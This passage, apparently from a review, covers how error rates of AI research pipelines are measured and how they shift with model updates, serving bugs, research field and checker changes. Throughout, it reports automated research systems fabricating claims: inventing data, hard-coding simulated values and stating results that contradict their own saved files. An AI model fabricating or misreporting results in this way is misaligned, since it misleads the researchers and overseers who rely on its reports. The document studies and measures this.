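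Of 6,978 claims, 21.2% were fabricated by this definition. The rate varied greatly between sources. AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS are automated research systems, while Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

| Source | Several agents | Code template | Human help | Claims fabricated | Claims not verifiable | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
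| AI Scientist (2024) | No | Yes | No | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | No | No | No | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | Unknown | No | Yes | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | Unknown | No | Yes | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | Yes | Unknown | No | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers seem to have a slightly lower fabrication rate than AI Scientist's papers, but FabScore could settle fewer than a third of their claims. Among the claims it could settle, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 14% in AI Scientist's. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 flagged fabrications they reviewed, but nobody searched for ones FabScore had missed, so all the rates may be too low.

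The table does not isolate the effect of scaffolds, because even the closest pair, AI Scientist and MLR-Agent, differed in models and tasks. Both use a single agent without human help, but AI Scientist edits an existing program (a code template), while MLR-Agent has to write its experiments from scratch. MLR-Agent fabricated over three times as often, despite having newer models (o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others). The lack of a template is a plausible reason, but MLR-Agent also worked on more open-ended research, so its tasks may have been harder.

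Factors are confounded when they vary together, so the data cannot be used to tell which one made the difference. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that FARS did well because of better models and a more sophisticated arrangement of agents, but FARS was also the newest system, and the table of its features leaves its models and use of templates blank. The effect of human help is confounded too, because only the conference papers had it and the models behind them are unknown. Accepted and rejected papers came from the same source, but the difference between them reflects which papers the conference selected. Measuring the effect of a template would require running one system on the same questions with and without it, as ARC Prize did with its two harnesses.

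The reasons for the fabrications are more useful to a laboratory than the ranking. In 65% of the data fabrications, the system used invented data instead of the real data the paper described. In 45% of the experiment fabrications, it wrote simulated or fixed values into the code instead of building part of the experiment. In 86% of the result fabrications, the reported result contradicted the system's own saved files. For example, one FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2. A scaffold that checked each reported number against the corresponding file could remove many of these contradictions without a better model, and a scaffold that lost track of its files could bring them back.

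### Tools and search indexes

About a fifth of the data fabrications named a dataset that was wrong or did not exist, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues think the likely cause was a lack of web search. Adding a search tool could prevent such errors, but it would also make the pipeline depend on whatever the search returns.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging whole AI systems instead of models alone, describes how search can go wrong. An outdated document, a badly matched passage or a deliberately contaminated index can produce a wrong answer with a citation, which makes it look better supported than an answer from the model's memory. Unlike a prompt, a search index can change without any decision by the laboratory. If the index stops covering a journal, the pipeline may cite an older result instead, and records of prompts and model versions will not show why.

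Heavy use can cause similar changes. Abbas and colleagues point out that a system close to its computing limits may cut the context short, search less or switch off a verifier. Its error rate could then be higher at busy times, even with the same prompts and nominal tools.

### Sampling and effort settings

The model's last step is to choose a token from the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing it is

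P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the right digit in a number a probability of 90% and one wrong digit 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of the wrong digit to 1.2%, and raising it to 1.5 increases the chance to about 19%. Lowering the temperature helps only if the right digit is the more probable one. If the wrong digit has a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, a temperature near zero produces the wrong digit almost every time. A lower temperature therefore makes occasional slips rarer but systematic mistakes more frequent, so it can raise or lower the error rate depending on which kind is more common.

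Reasoning effort usually matters more in current models, and providers set its default. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much less waiting. Claude Code users could change the setting back, but most kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that paying users of some other Anthropic products could not change it. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

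The bug that cleared old reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April and overlapped with the lower default. The prompt line followed on 16 April. Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings throughout March and April worked with five different configurations, counting only these three changes.

### Serving software

The provider's serving software sends each user's request to a machine, performs the model's calculations and selects the tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how three faults in this software made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 while the model names stayed the same.

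The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August. A routine change to how traffic was shared between machines made it worse on 29 August, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. Willison quoted an Anthropic notice that Opus 4.1 had given poorer answers for 56.5 hours.

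The third began when engineers rewrote part of the token selection code to fix it and removed an old workaround, which had been hiding a bug in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method now sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the machine handled together), so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

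A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect in an audit. If misrouting doubled a 2% error rate in the affected requests, the overall rate would have been 2.02% in early August and 2.3% in the worst hour. Neither is distinguishable from 2% in a sample of 300 claims. Most of the extra errors would have been in a few reports, because once the software had sent a conversation to a wrong server, it tended to keep sending it there. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message. The misrouting rate also depended on where a customer bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

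Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Engineers had seen complaints online but could not connect them to a particular change. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and it attributes the whole episode to bugs.

Most providers publish far less. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, users complained that the model had become worse since its first days, and a reply said that OpenAI had recently released a fix but gave no cause. Such impressions are weak evidence, since people notice more faults as they get used to a model. Still, a laboratory that used GPT-5.5 in that period cannot tell from the thread which of its reports to recheck.

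### Detecting a change without judging claims

A user can test for an unannounced change without judging whether any research claim is true. The simplest way is to rerun a reference set and compare the new results with the old. The user can also collect many answers to the same prompts before and after the suspected change, then test whether both sets could have come from the same source. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the user can compare those directly.

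Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared all three. They made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them a little further, deleting some of their parameters or adding random noise. For the reference set, they used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compared accuracy question by question, so that newly correct answers could not offset newly wrong ones. For the comparison of outputs, they used an existing test that measures how much two collections of 50-token answers differ.

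Their own method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary a little even when nothing has changed, because other users' requests and different machines affect the arithmetic. So the method takes ten readings before a possible change and ten after, and averages each token's value in each group. It then calculates the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To find out whether that difference could be chance, it uses a permutation test, which shuffles the twenty readings into two random groups many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.

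The scores below measure how reliably each method ranks altered models above unaltered ones. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Score (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set of 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of two sets of answers | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |

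The intervals for the reference set and the token probabilities overlap, so the large difference between them is cost. Token probabilities could reveal changes as small as one step of further training, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. Their method looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, which they call border inputs. Suppose only two tokens are possible and p is the probability of the first. For a small change in the gap between their raw scores, the squared effect on p, divided by the variance of a single answer, is proportional to

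p(1 − p) / T²

When two tokens are tied, p is one half, so this quantity grows without limit as the temperature falls to zero. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the quantity falls to zero. At a temperature of 0.001, widening the gap from 0 to 0.01 raises the first token's probability from 50% to 99.995%, while widening it from 2 to 2.01 has no visible effect.

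A user can find border inputs without access to the model's internals by sending many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services in the study. If a prompt that used to alternate between two answers now always produces the same one, something has probably changed.

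Unannounced changes seem to occur regularly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 probable changes. The yearly rate per service was about 2.2 at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at the provider Chutes. If a service changed at random once a year on average, a three-month audit would have a 22% chance of spanning a change. But nobody confirmed the changes independently, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip.

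Each method misses some changes. A reference set reveals only changes that affect its questions, and it may be too easy to show a small loss of ability. Comparing two collections of answers missed many small alterations. The one-token tests are sensitive to changes in the model but cannot detect changes elsewhere in the pipeline. Anthropic's three changes in the spring of 2026 affected Claude Code and related products but not the service that developers call directly, so a one-token test of that service would have shown no fault while the agent was losing its memory. Ten short requests would not reliably detect a fault like the misrouting of August 2025 either, because it affected 0.8% of requests and the chance that even one of the ten would reach a wrong server is under 8%.

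### From a detected change to an error rate

None of these tests shows whether the pipeline now makes more errors. The most sensitive tests are the least informative about this, because a single training step or a different chip can trigger them without changing any claim in a report. After a detected change, the laboratory's old error rate may no longer apply, and the new rate could be higher, lower or the same.

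The drift statistic proposed by Abbas and colleagues is closer to what users care about, because it compares the whole system's decisions. For versions t and t + 1, it is

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from normal use, and g is the type of outcome the system chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The laboratory estimates D by running both versions on a fixed set of requests. D would reveal that a new version leaves fewer questions unanswered, as o3 apparently did. But Abbas and colleagues warn that a nonzero D is not a failure in itself, since the new decisions may be better. D also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version reported a correlation of 0.82 and the new one reports 0.28, D stays at zero because both answered.

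Comparing the content of the answers can tell the laboratory more, provided it already has an error rate for the old version. Take a set of questions with one right answer each. Let e be the old version's error rate on them, and now let D be the share on which the two versions' answers differ in substance. The new error rate e′ must then satisfy

|D − e| ≤ e′ ≤ D + e

The upper limit holds because a new answer can be wrong only if it differs from the old one or repeats an old error. For the lower limit, if D is larger than e, at most e of the changed answers were wrong before, so at least D − e were right. Those are now wrong, because each question has only one right answer. If D is smaller than e, at least e − D of the old errors remain.

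If the old error rate was 2% and 5% of the answers changed, the new rate is between 3% and 7%. The laboratory can therefore tell that the rate has risen without judging any new answers. The rate must have risen whenever the share of changed answers is more than twice the old error rate. But the laboratory's 2% is only an estimate, with an interval that extends to 4.3%, so more than 8.6% of the answers would have to change before it could conclude with much confidence that the rate had risen. For an unreliable system, the limits are too wide to narrow down the new rate much. For GPT-4 on the medical exam, an old error rate of 13.4% and changes in 12.2% of the answers would put the new rate anywhere from 1.2% to 25.6%. The measured rate was 17.6%.

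The same reasoning provides a check on the old audit. If a configuration has error rate e, two runs of it can disagree on at most a fraction 2e of such questions, because at least one run must be wrong wherever they differ. If the laboratory runs its pipeline twice with nothing changed and the answers differ on 6% of the questions, the error rate across the whole set is at least 3%, so an audited rate of 2% cannot be right for that set.

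## How a change of research domain or claim type moves the rate

A laboratory's error rate can change when its researchers ask different questions, even if the model, prompts and scaffold stay the same. If an audit finds a 2% error rate on protein data, that figure may be too low or too high once the pipeline moves to solar cells or produces more interpretation and fewer numbers.

### Three kinds of shift

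Statisticians call this kind of change dataset shift. In the definitions of its main types, X is everything available to the pipeline, such as the question and the data, and Y is the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. This happens when a laboratory that mostly asked for data analysis begins to ask for literature reviews, while each kind of question stays as hard as it was before.

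In prior probability shift, the base rate of the answers, P(Y), changes, but the evidence that each answer tends to produce, P(X|Y), does not. Suppose a pipeline tests whether genes are linked to a disease, and it detects 80% of real links and wrongly flags 5% of the other genes. If 500 of 1,000 candidate genes have a real link, the pipeline reports 400 true links and 25 false ones, so 5.9% of its reported links are wrong. If it moves to a disease where only 100 of 1,000 candidates have a real link, it reports 80 true links and 45 false ones, so 36% are wrong. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct a classifier's predictions for such a change with Bayes' theorem if the new base rate is known. In research the base rate is usually unknown, because the purpose of the work is to find out which hypotheses are true.

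Concept shift is a change in the relation between the evidence and the correct answer. In a randomised trial, a large difference between treated and untreated patients is good evidence that the drug works. In ordinary hospital records, the same difference may only mean that doctors gave the drug to healthier patients. A pipeline that learned to write "the drug reduces mortality" from trial data will make false claims from hospital records, even if its arithmetic is correct. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common a class is, calls this the hardest type of shift and reports no such method designed to counter it.

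It can be difficult to tell which type of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from prior probability shift. If a pipeline reports fewer positive results in a new field, fewer hypotheses may be true there, or researchers may be asking it different kinds of questions. To find out which, someone has to check a sample of the new claims.

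### From 1.8% to 4.0% with the same pipeline

The effect of a change in the mix of claim types is the easiest of the three to calculate. The hypothetical pipeline below makes three kinds of claim, each with a fixed error rate, and its users begin to ask for more interpretation.

| Kind of claim | Error rate | Old share | Old errors per 1,000 claims | New share | New errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
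| Numbers from data files | 1% | 60% | 6 | 40% | 4 |
| Citations | 2% | 35% | 7 | 30% | 6 |
| Interpretations | 10% | 5% | 5 | 30% | 30 |
| All | | 100% | 18 | 100% | 40 |

The pipeline's overall error rate rises from 1.8% to 4.0%, although its error rate on each kind of claim has not changed. Rerunning the reference set would not reveal the increase, because the set still has the same tasks in the same proportions.

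The choice of agent can also change the mix of claims. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the same 13 computer science topics and had each write 39 papers. Codex mostly wrote empirical studies (87% of its papers) and wrote no theorems, while Kimi Code mostly proposed new methods (79%). A laboratory that switched between Codex and Kimi Code would change its mix of claims along with its error rates, even if its research questions stayed the same.

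### Kinds of claim

The 10% for interpretations is invented, but interpretations also did worst in the outside check of Kosmos. Mitchener and colleagues let the experts answer "unsure" at first. When the reason was a badly formed statement, they clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. The experts ultimately rejected 42% of the synthesis statements, 18% of the literature statements and 15% of the data analysis statements.

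With only 19 synthesis statements, some of that gap could be luck. If synthesis and data analysis had the same true error rate and the statements were independent, a difference this large would occur about one time in 50. The difference between data analysis and literature is too small to distinguish from chance. Mitchener and colleagues think synthesis did badly because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and their evaluators also noticed that it overstated its claims. A better search tool would probably not fix either problem.

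A single citation contains several claims: that the source exists, that its details are right, and that it supports the sentence. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured some of these separately in *HalluHard*. They asked models difficult questions with two follow-ups each, required citations, and had an AI judge read the cited sources. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with web search cited a missing or incorrect source in 6.4% of claims, but in 51.6% the source did not support what the model had written. For Claude Opus 4.5 with search, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. An auditor who only confirmed that each source exists would miss most of these errors.

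*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found a similar gap in bibliographic details. Of 641 references suggested by AI models from mid-2025, few were fabricated, but 408 cited real papers with at least one detail wrong.

The error rate for a kind of claim also depends heavily on the system. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) divides research claims into citations, numbers, descriptions of method and conclusions, and audits 75 papers by five automated systems, all on problems in computer systems. Among the four systems built by others, up to 21% of references did not exist, and the share of papers whose method section matched the code ranged from 20% to 80%. The researchers' own system had no invented references among 337 and a matching method section in 14 of 15 papers. They had an interest in that result,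 but the other four systems alone vary too much for a laboratory to look up a typical error rate for method claims.

### Fields

Fan and colleagues also compared fields. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, except for coding, where it gives the percentage of whole responses that used a nonexistent software package or function.

| Configuration | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
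|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

These rates are high partly because the test is meant to be hard. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The differences between fields in each row are more useful than the rates themselves. Without search, both models failed about twice as often on research questions as on legal ones. With search, GPT-5.2 still did worse on research, while Opus 4.5 did about equally well in all four fields. A laboratory that measured the two-to-one ratio in one configuration could not apply it to another.

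Fan and colleagues suggest that some of the difference arose because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are mainly available as PDFs. GPT more often cited papers, while Claude more often cited encyclopaedic sources, which it could presumably read. If they are right, part of a field's apparent difficulty comes from the file format of its sources.

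They also ran a smaller test, with 350 short questions from five fields, in which the field seemed to make little difference. Obscurity mattered much more. The models often guessed about real but little-known papers and artworks, and were more likely to decline when the item was invented. Differences between fields may therefore partly reflect how much has been written about the subject.

On a larger set of short questions, though, the ranking of models did change with the field. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 questions in six domains and scored them by right answers minus wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to choose a model for a new field by its overall score.

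*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit across fields, checked 111 million references in published research, whether or not an AI helped to write it. It measured how far the share of references with no matching title had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science, law and the humanities. It was 0.39% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, 0.27% in a sample of biomedical journal articles, and 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv.

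The ninefold difference between social science and biology could arise even if models invented the same share of the references they supplied in both fields. If that share were 5%, and models supplied 4% of all references in biology and 38% in social science, the published rates would be 0.2% and 1.9%. Zhao and colleagues found more missing references in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, so differences in how much each field uses AI probably explain some of the gap.

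### Sampling each kind separately

If the mix of claims changes but the error rate for each kind stays the same, a laboratory can correct its overall error rate without judging any new claims. This requires stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides claims into kinds, or strata, and measures an error rate for each from a separate random sample. When the mix changes, the auditor counts the claims of each kind in the new reports and averages the old error rates, weighted by those counts. Sorting claims into kinds is much faster than finding out whether they are true.

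The uncertainty also depends on the new mix. If w′ is a kind's new share, e its estimated error rate and n the number of claims checked, the standard error of the reweighted rate is

√( Σ w′² e(1 − e) / n )

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. If the laboratory in the worked example checks 300 claims, an ordinary random sample would contain about 180 numbers, 105 citations and 15 interpretations. A stratified sample could have 100 of each.

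| How the 300 claims are chosen | Standard error for the old mix | Standard error for the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the old mix | 0.76 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 of each kind | 0.79 points | 1.1 points |

Compared with an ordinary sample, a sample with equal numbers of each claim type estimates the error rate almost as accurately for the old mix of claims and with less than half the uncertainty for the new mix. The ordinary sample does worse on the new mix because it contains so few of the claims that later become common.

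Auditors can also stratify by how much an error would matter. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this by favouring important and risky claims when selecting 40 per report for experts to check. This uses experts' time well, but the error rate among those claims needs reweighting before it can describe the whole report.

### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting can't account for a kind of claim that the old audit never sampled. Suppose a tenth of the claims in the new reports are mathematical proofs. Even if the other claims are wrong 1.8% of the time, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.6%, if every proof is right, to 11.6%, if every proof is wrong, and the only way to narrow that range is to check some proofs.

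A change in the error rate within one kind of claim is more dangerous, because the old audit contains no evidence of it. The label "citation" covers both famous papers and papers that five people have cited, but the results of Fan and colleagues suggest that models are much less reliable on the obscure ones. If interpretations in the new field are wrong 15% of the time instead of 10%, the true overall rate is 5.5%, but the reweighted estimate is still 4.0%. Base-rate and concept shifts usually have this effect, since they change how often the same kind of evidence leads to a false claim.

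Dividing the claims more finely, for example into citations of well-known and obscure papers, helps only if each group is large enough to give a reliable error rate. The ordinary sample above contains 15 interpretations. If the true error rate for interpretations is 10%, there is a 21% chance that all 15 are right. The laboratory would then record an error rate of zero for interpretations and predict an overall rate of about 1.0% for the new mix, a quarter of the true figure.

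The 29% error rate calculated earlier for Kosmos reports that are half synthesis has the same weakness. Its rough 95% interval is wide, from 17% to 41%, mostly because the experts checked so few synthesis statements. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that the 600 questions they published, a tenth of their total, are enough to estimate a model's overall score but not its score in one domain (100 questions on average) or one topic (14 on average). A laboratory that split 300 claims by three kinds and six fields would have about 17 in each group.

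### Success as a reason to move

People usually take a pipeline into a new field because it did well in an old one, which makes the old error rate a biased estimate of the rate in the new field.

Part of the bias is luck. Suppose a laboratory tries a pipeline in five fields and checks 100 claims in each, and the true error rate is 4% everywhere. There is a 73% chance that at least one field will show an error rate of 2% or less. If the laboratory uses that result to justify expanding to a new field, it will probably find a higher error rate there, even though the new field is no harder.

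An error rate measured in a pipeline's first field also reflects the work people did to make the pipeline succeed there. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos can operate in any domain, and they show it working in six, from metabolomics to materials science. But for its run on solar cells, someone who knew the field had noted in the prompt that Kosmos had previously miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's performance, and had instructed it to prefer the values in a summary table. In a new field, no one has yet made such corrections. Mitchener and colleagues also report that Kosmos worked best with clean, clearly labelled data and did not excel at analysing raw images or raw sequencing files, so its error rate could rise in fields that rely on those.

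A pipeline can also carry over practices that don't suit the new field. All three agents that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote their experiments in Python with some shell scripts, even for operating system design, where C or C++ would be more usual. Regulators of medical products limit such shifts by approving each product for a stated use, but a laboratory can move its research pipeline to a new subject by typing a different question.

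One way to support a claim of generality is to check every field. *The Denario project* (2025) presents papers that one system wrote in about ten disciplines, including astrophysics, chemistry and medicine, with scores and comments from experts in those disciplines. This provides some evidence from each field, although expert scores are not error rates.

### Why some fields are harder to check

Fields also differ in how easy it is to tell a right claim from a wrong one. It is relatively easy in formally verified mathematics, where the author writes the proof in a formal language and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, which a mathematician can judge without reading the proof.

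Claims about code and computed results come next, because a checker who has the program can often run it again. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 attempt to reproduce 204 papers from *Science* using materials requested from their authors. The attempt succeeded for about one paper in four. Humans wrote those papers, and a failed reproduction leaves a result unconfirmed but does not mean it is false.

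Checking what the literature supports takes longer. In a test by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and judge about 120 claims from ten answers. Huang and colleagues found that a single claim in a research report can take hours to check, and that checking becomes much harder even slightly outside an expert's specialism. They gave claims to PhD-level specialists in subjects such as public health, education and control theory, and hid some with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly, even in their own fields. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists misjudged at least 24% of the claims with errors, even if they also misjudged every sound one.

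Most detailed audits of AI-written papers are in computing because checking is easier there. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) limits its survey to research on AI and machine learning because reviewers can inspect the code and other materials. Meng and colleagues audited only computer science papers, as did Zhang and colleagues. A laboratory that takes a pipeline from machine learning to public health therefore has less published evidence to rely on and will need more expert time to check each of its own claims.

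## When the checking changes and the work does not

The reported error rate can change while the pipeline keeps producing the same claims, because the checker has changed. The company behind an AI checker may update the model, an engineer may rewrite its instructions, or one expert reviewer may replace another.

### From 2.6% to 4.8% with no new errors

A checker can miss a wrong claim or flag a correct one. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong claims it catches, and its specificity is the share of correct claims it passes. If e is the true error rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the reported rate is

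r = es + (1 − e)(1 − c)

The first term is the errors caught and the second is the false alarms. Suppose the true error rate is 2% and the laboratory's checker has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. An update raises the sensitivity to 0.95 and lowers the specificity to 0.97. The table shows the results each version would give on the same 10,000 claims.

| | Old checker | Updated checker |
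|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught, out of 200 | 160 | 190 |
| Correct claims flagged, out of 9,800 | 98 | 294 |
| All flagged claims | 258 | 484 |
| Reported error rate | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 62% | 39% |

The reported rate nearly doubles, but only 30 of the 226 extra flags are real errors. There are 49 correct claims for every wrong one, so losing two points of specificity adds far more flags than gaining fifteen points of sensitivity.

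Misses and false alarms cancel out at one true error rate, (1 − c) / (2 − s − c). This threshold is just under 5% for the old checker and 37.5% for the updated one. A checker reports too many errors when the true rate is below its threshold, so both versions overstate the error rate of a pipeline that makes few errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent threshold for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

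### Correcting the reported rate

Solving the formula for e gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

e = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for AI judges too. They treat a correct answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is called specificity here, and their "specificity" is called sensitivity. With the exact values of s and c, the correction gives 2% for both checkers.

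In practice, the laboratory has to estimate s and c by running the checker on an adjudicated set, a fixed set of claims already judged true or false. Suppose the set contains 100 correct claims. The old checker would flag one of them on average, but the actual number could easily be different. The next table shows how the corrected rate depends on the number flagged, assuming the laboratory knows the sensitivity and the reported rate exactly.

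| Correct claims flagged, out of 100 | Probability | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 37% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.7% |
| 3 or more | 8% | Below zero |

The correction is unstable because it subtracts one small number from another. The old checker flags 2.58% of claims, and the laboratory has to subtract roughly one point of false alarms. If its figure for false alarms is off by one point, the estimated error rate shifts by more than half of the true rate. A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Using 0.75 instead of 0.80 would give 2.1%.

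*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. It estimated the judge's specificity for the film catalogue from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. In the notation used here, with n audited claims and an adjudicated set of m₁ wrong and m₀ correct claims, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

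[ r(1 − r)/n + e²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − e)²c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / (s + c − 1)²

With 300 audited claims and an adjudicated set of 100 correct and 100 wrong claims, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. With a perfect checker it would be 0.8. Uncertainty about sensitivity contributes less than half a percent of the variance, because e² is so small. An adjudicated set used to correct a low error rate should therefore consist mostly of correct claims, although people assembling one will naturally collect mistakes. For this checker, the formula gives the smallest variance with about twelve correct claims for each wrong one.

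The denominator, s + c − 1, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags correct and wrong claims equally often. Dividing by a value near zero magnifies every other mistake in the calculation, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

### Two agents on the same 30 papers

FabScore, which checks AI-written papers against their code, can run on different coding agents. Chen and colleagues ran it with two agents on the same 30 papers and asked human experts to review every fabrication the agents flagged.

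| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by experts | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |

Precision is the share of flags that are real errors. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for their main study for its higher precision, which is sensible when a flag amounts to an accusation of fabrication but less so for estimating how common fabrication is. Codex found at least 270 real fabrications, so Claude Code caught at most 53% of them, provided both agents divided the papers into claims the same way. The main study's fabrication rates are therefore probably too low.

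Neither agent's exact sensitivity or specificity is known, and precision is a poor substitute for specificity. In the worked example, the updated checker has a specificity of 97%, meaning it passes 97% of correct claims, but a precision of only 39%, meaning 39% of the claims it flags are actually wrong.

### One version name, two results

A checker can also change without the laboratory's knowledge. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studied an agent that learned from an AI judge, GPT-4o. The agent chose among 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step. The judge compared each answer with a standard one, and the agent used the winning strategies more often. Liu measured how much training on text tasks changed which strategies the agent later preferred on visual tasks.

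In May 2026, the effect was strong in all eight runs, averaging 1.18 on a scale where Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. Both batches requested the same dated version of the judge, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

The evidence for an update is weaker than that. Both batches reached GPT-4o through a third-party proxy, and when Liu repeated the experiment by another route on 27 June, the strong effect returned. Liu calls this repeat an official API replication in one passage but writes in another that no such replication was attempted. A technical fault could also explain the zeros. The agent chose its strategies at random, so the runs should have differed at least slightly if the judge's verdicts were reaching it.

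This is a single case, and its cause is uncertain. But whatever the cause, if a laboratory had used that proxy to check claims, its May and June verdicts would not have been comparable, even though the version name would have been the same for both.

### How good automated checkers are now

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error, so a person would have had to read about 16 flags to find one that did.

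Those results are now out of date. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested newer systems on 29 errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the harder ones, found 26 (89.7%).

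These numbers overstate the improvement since 2025. Jayaram and colleagues warn that their figures are not directly comparable with SPOT's, because their grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. They also tested only errors in equations and proofs, which o3 was already good at finding. Given four attempts, it had found 62.6% of that type. They report no precision for this test. When authors at two computer science conferences tried the tool, 56% of those surveyed at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

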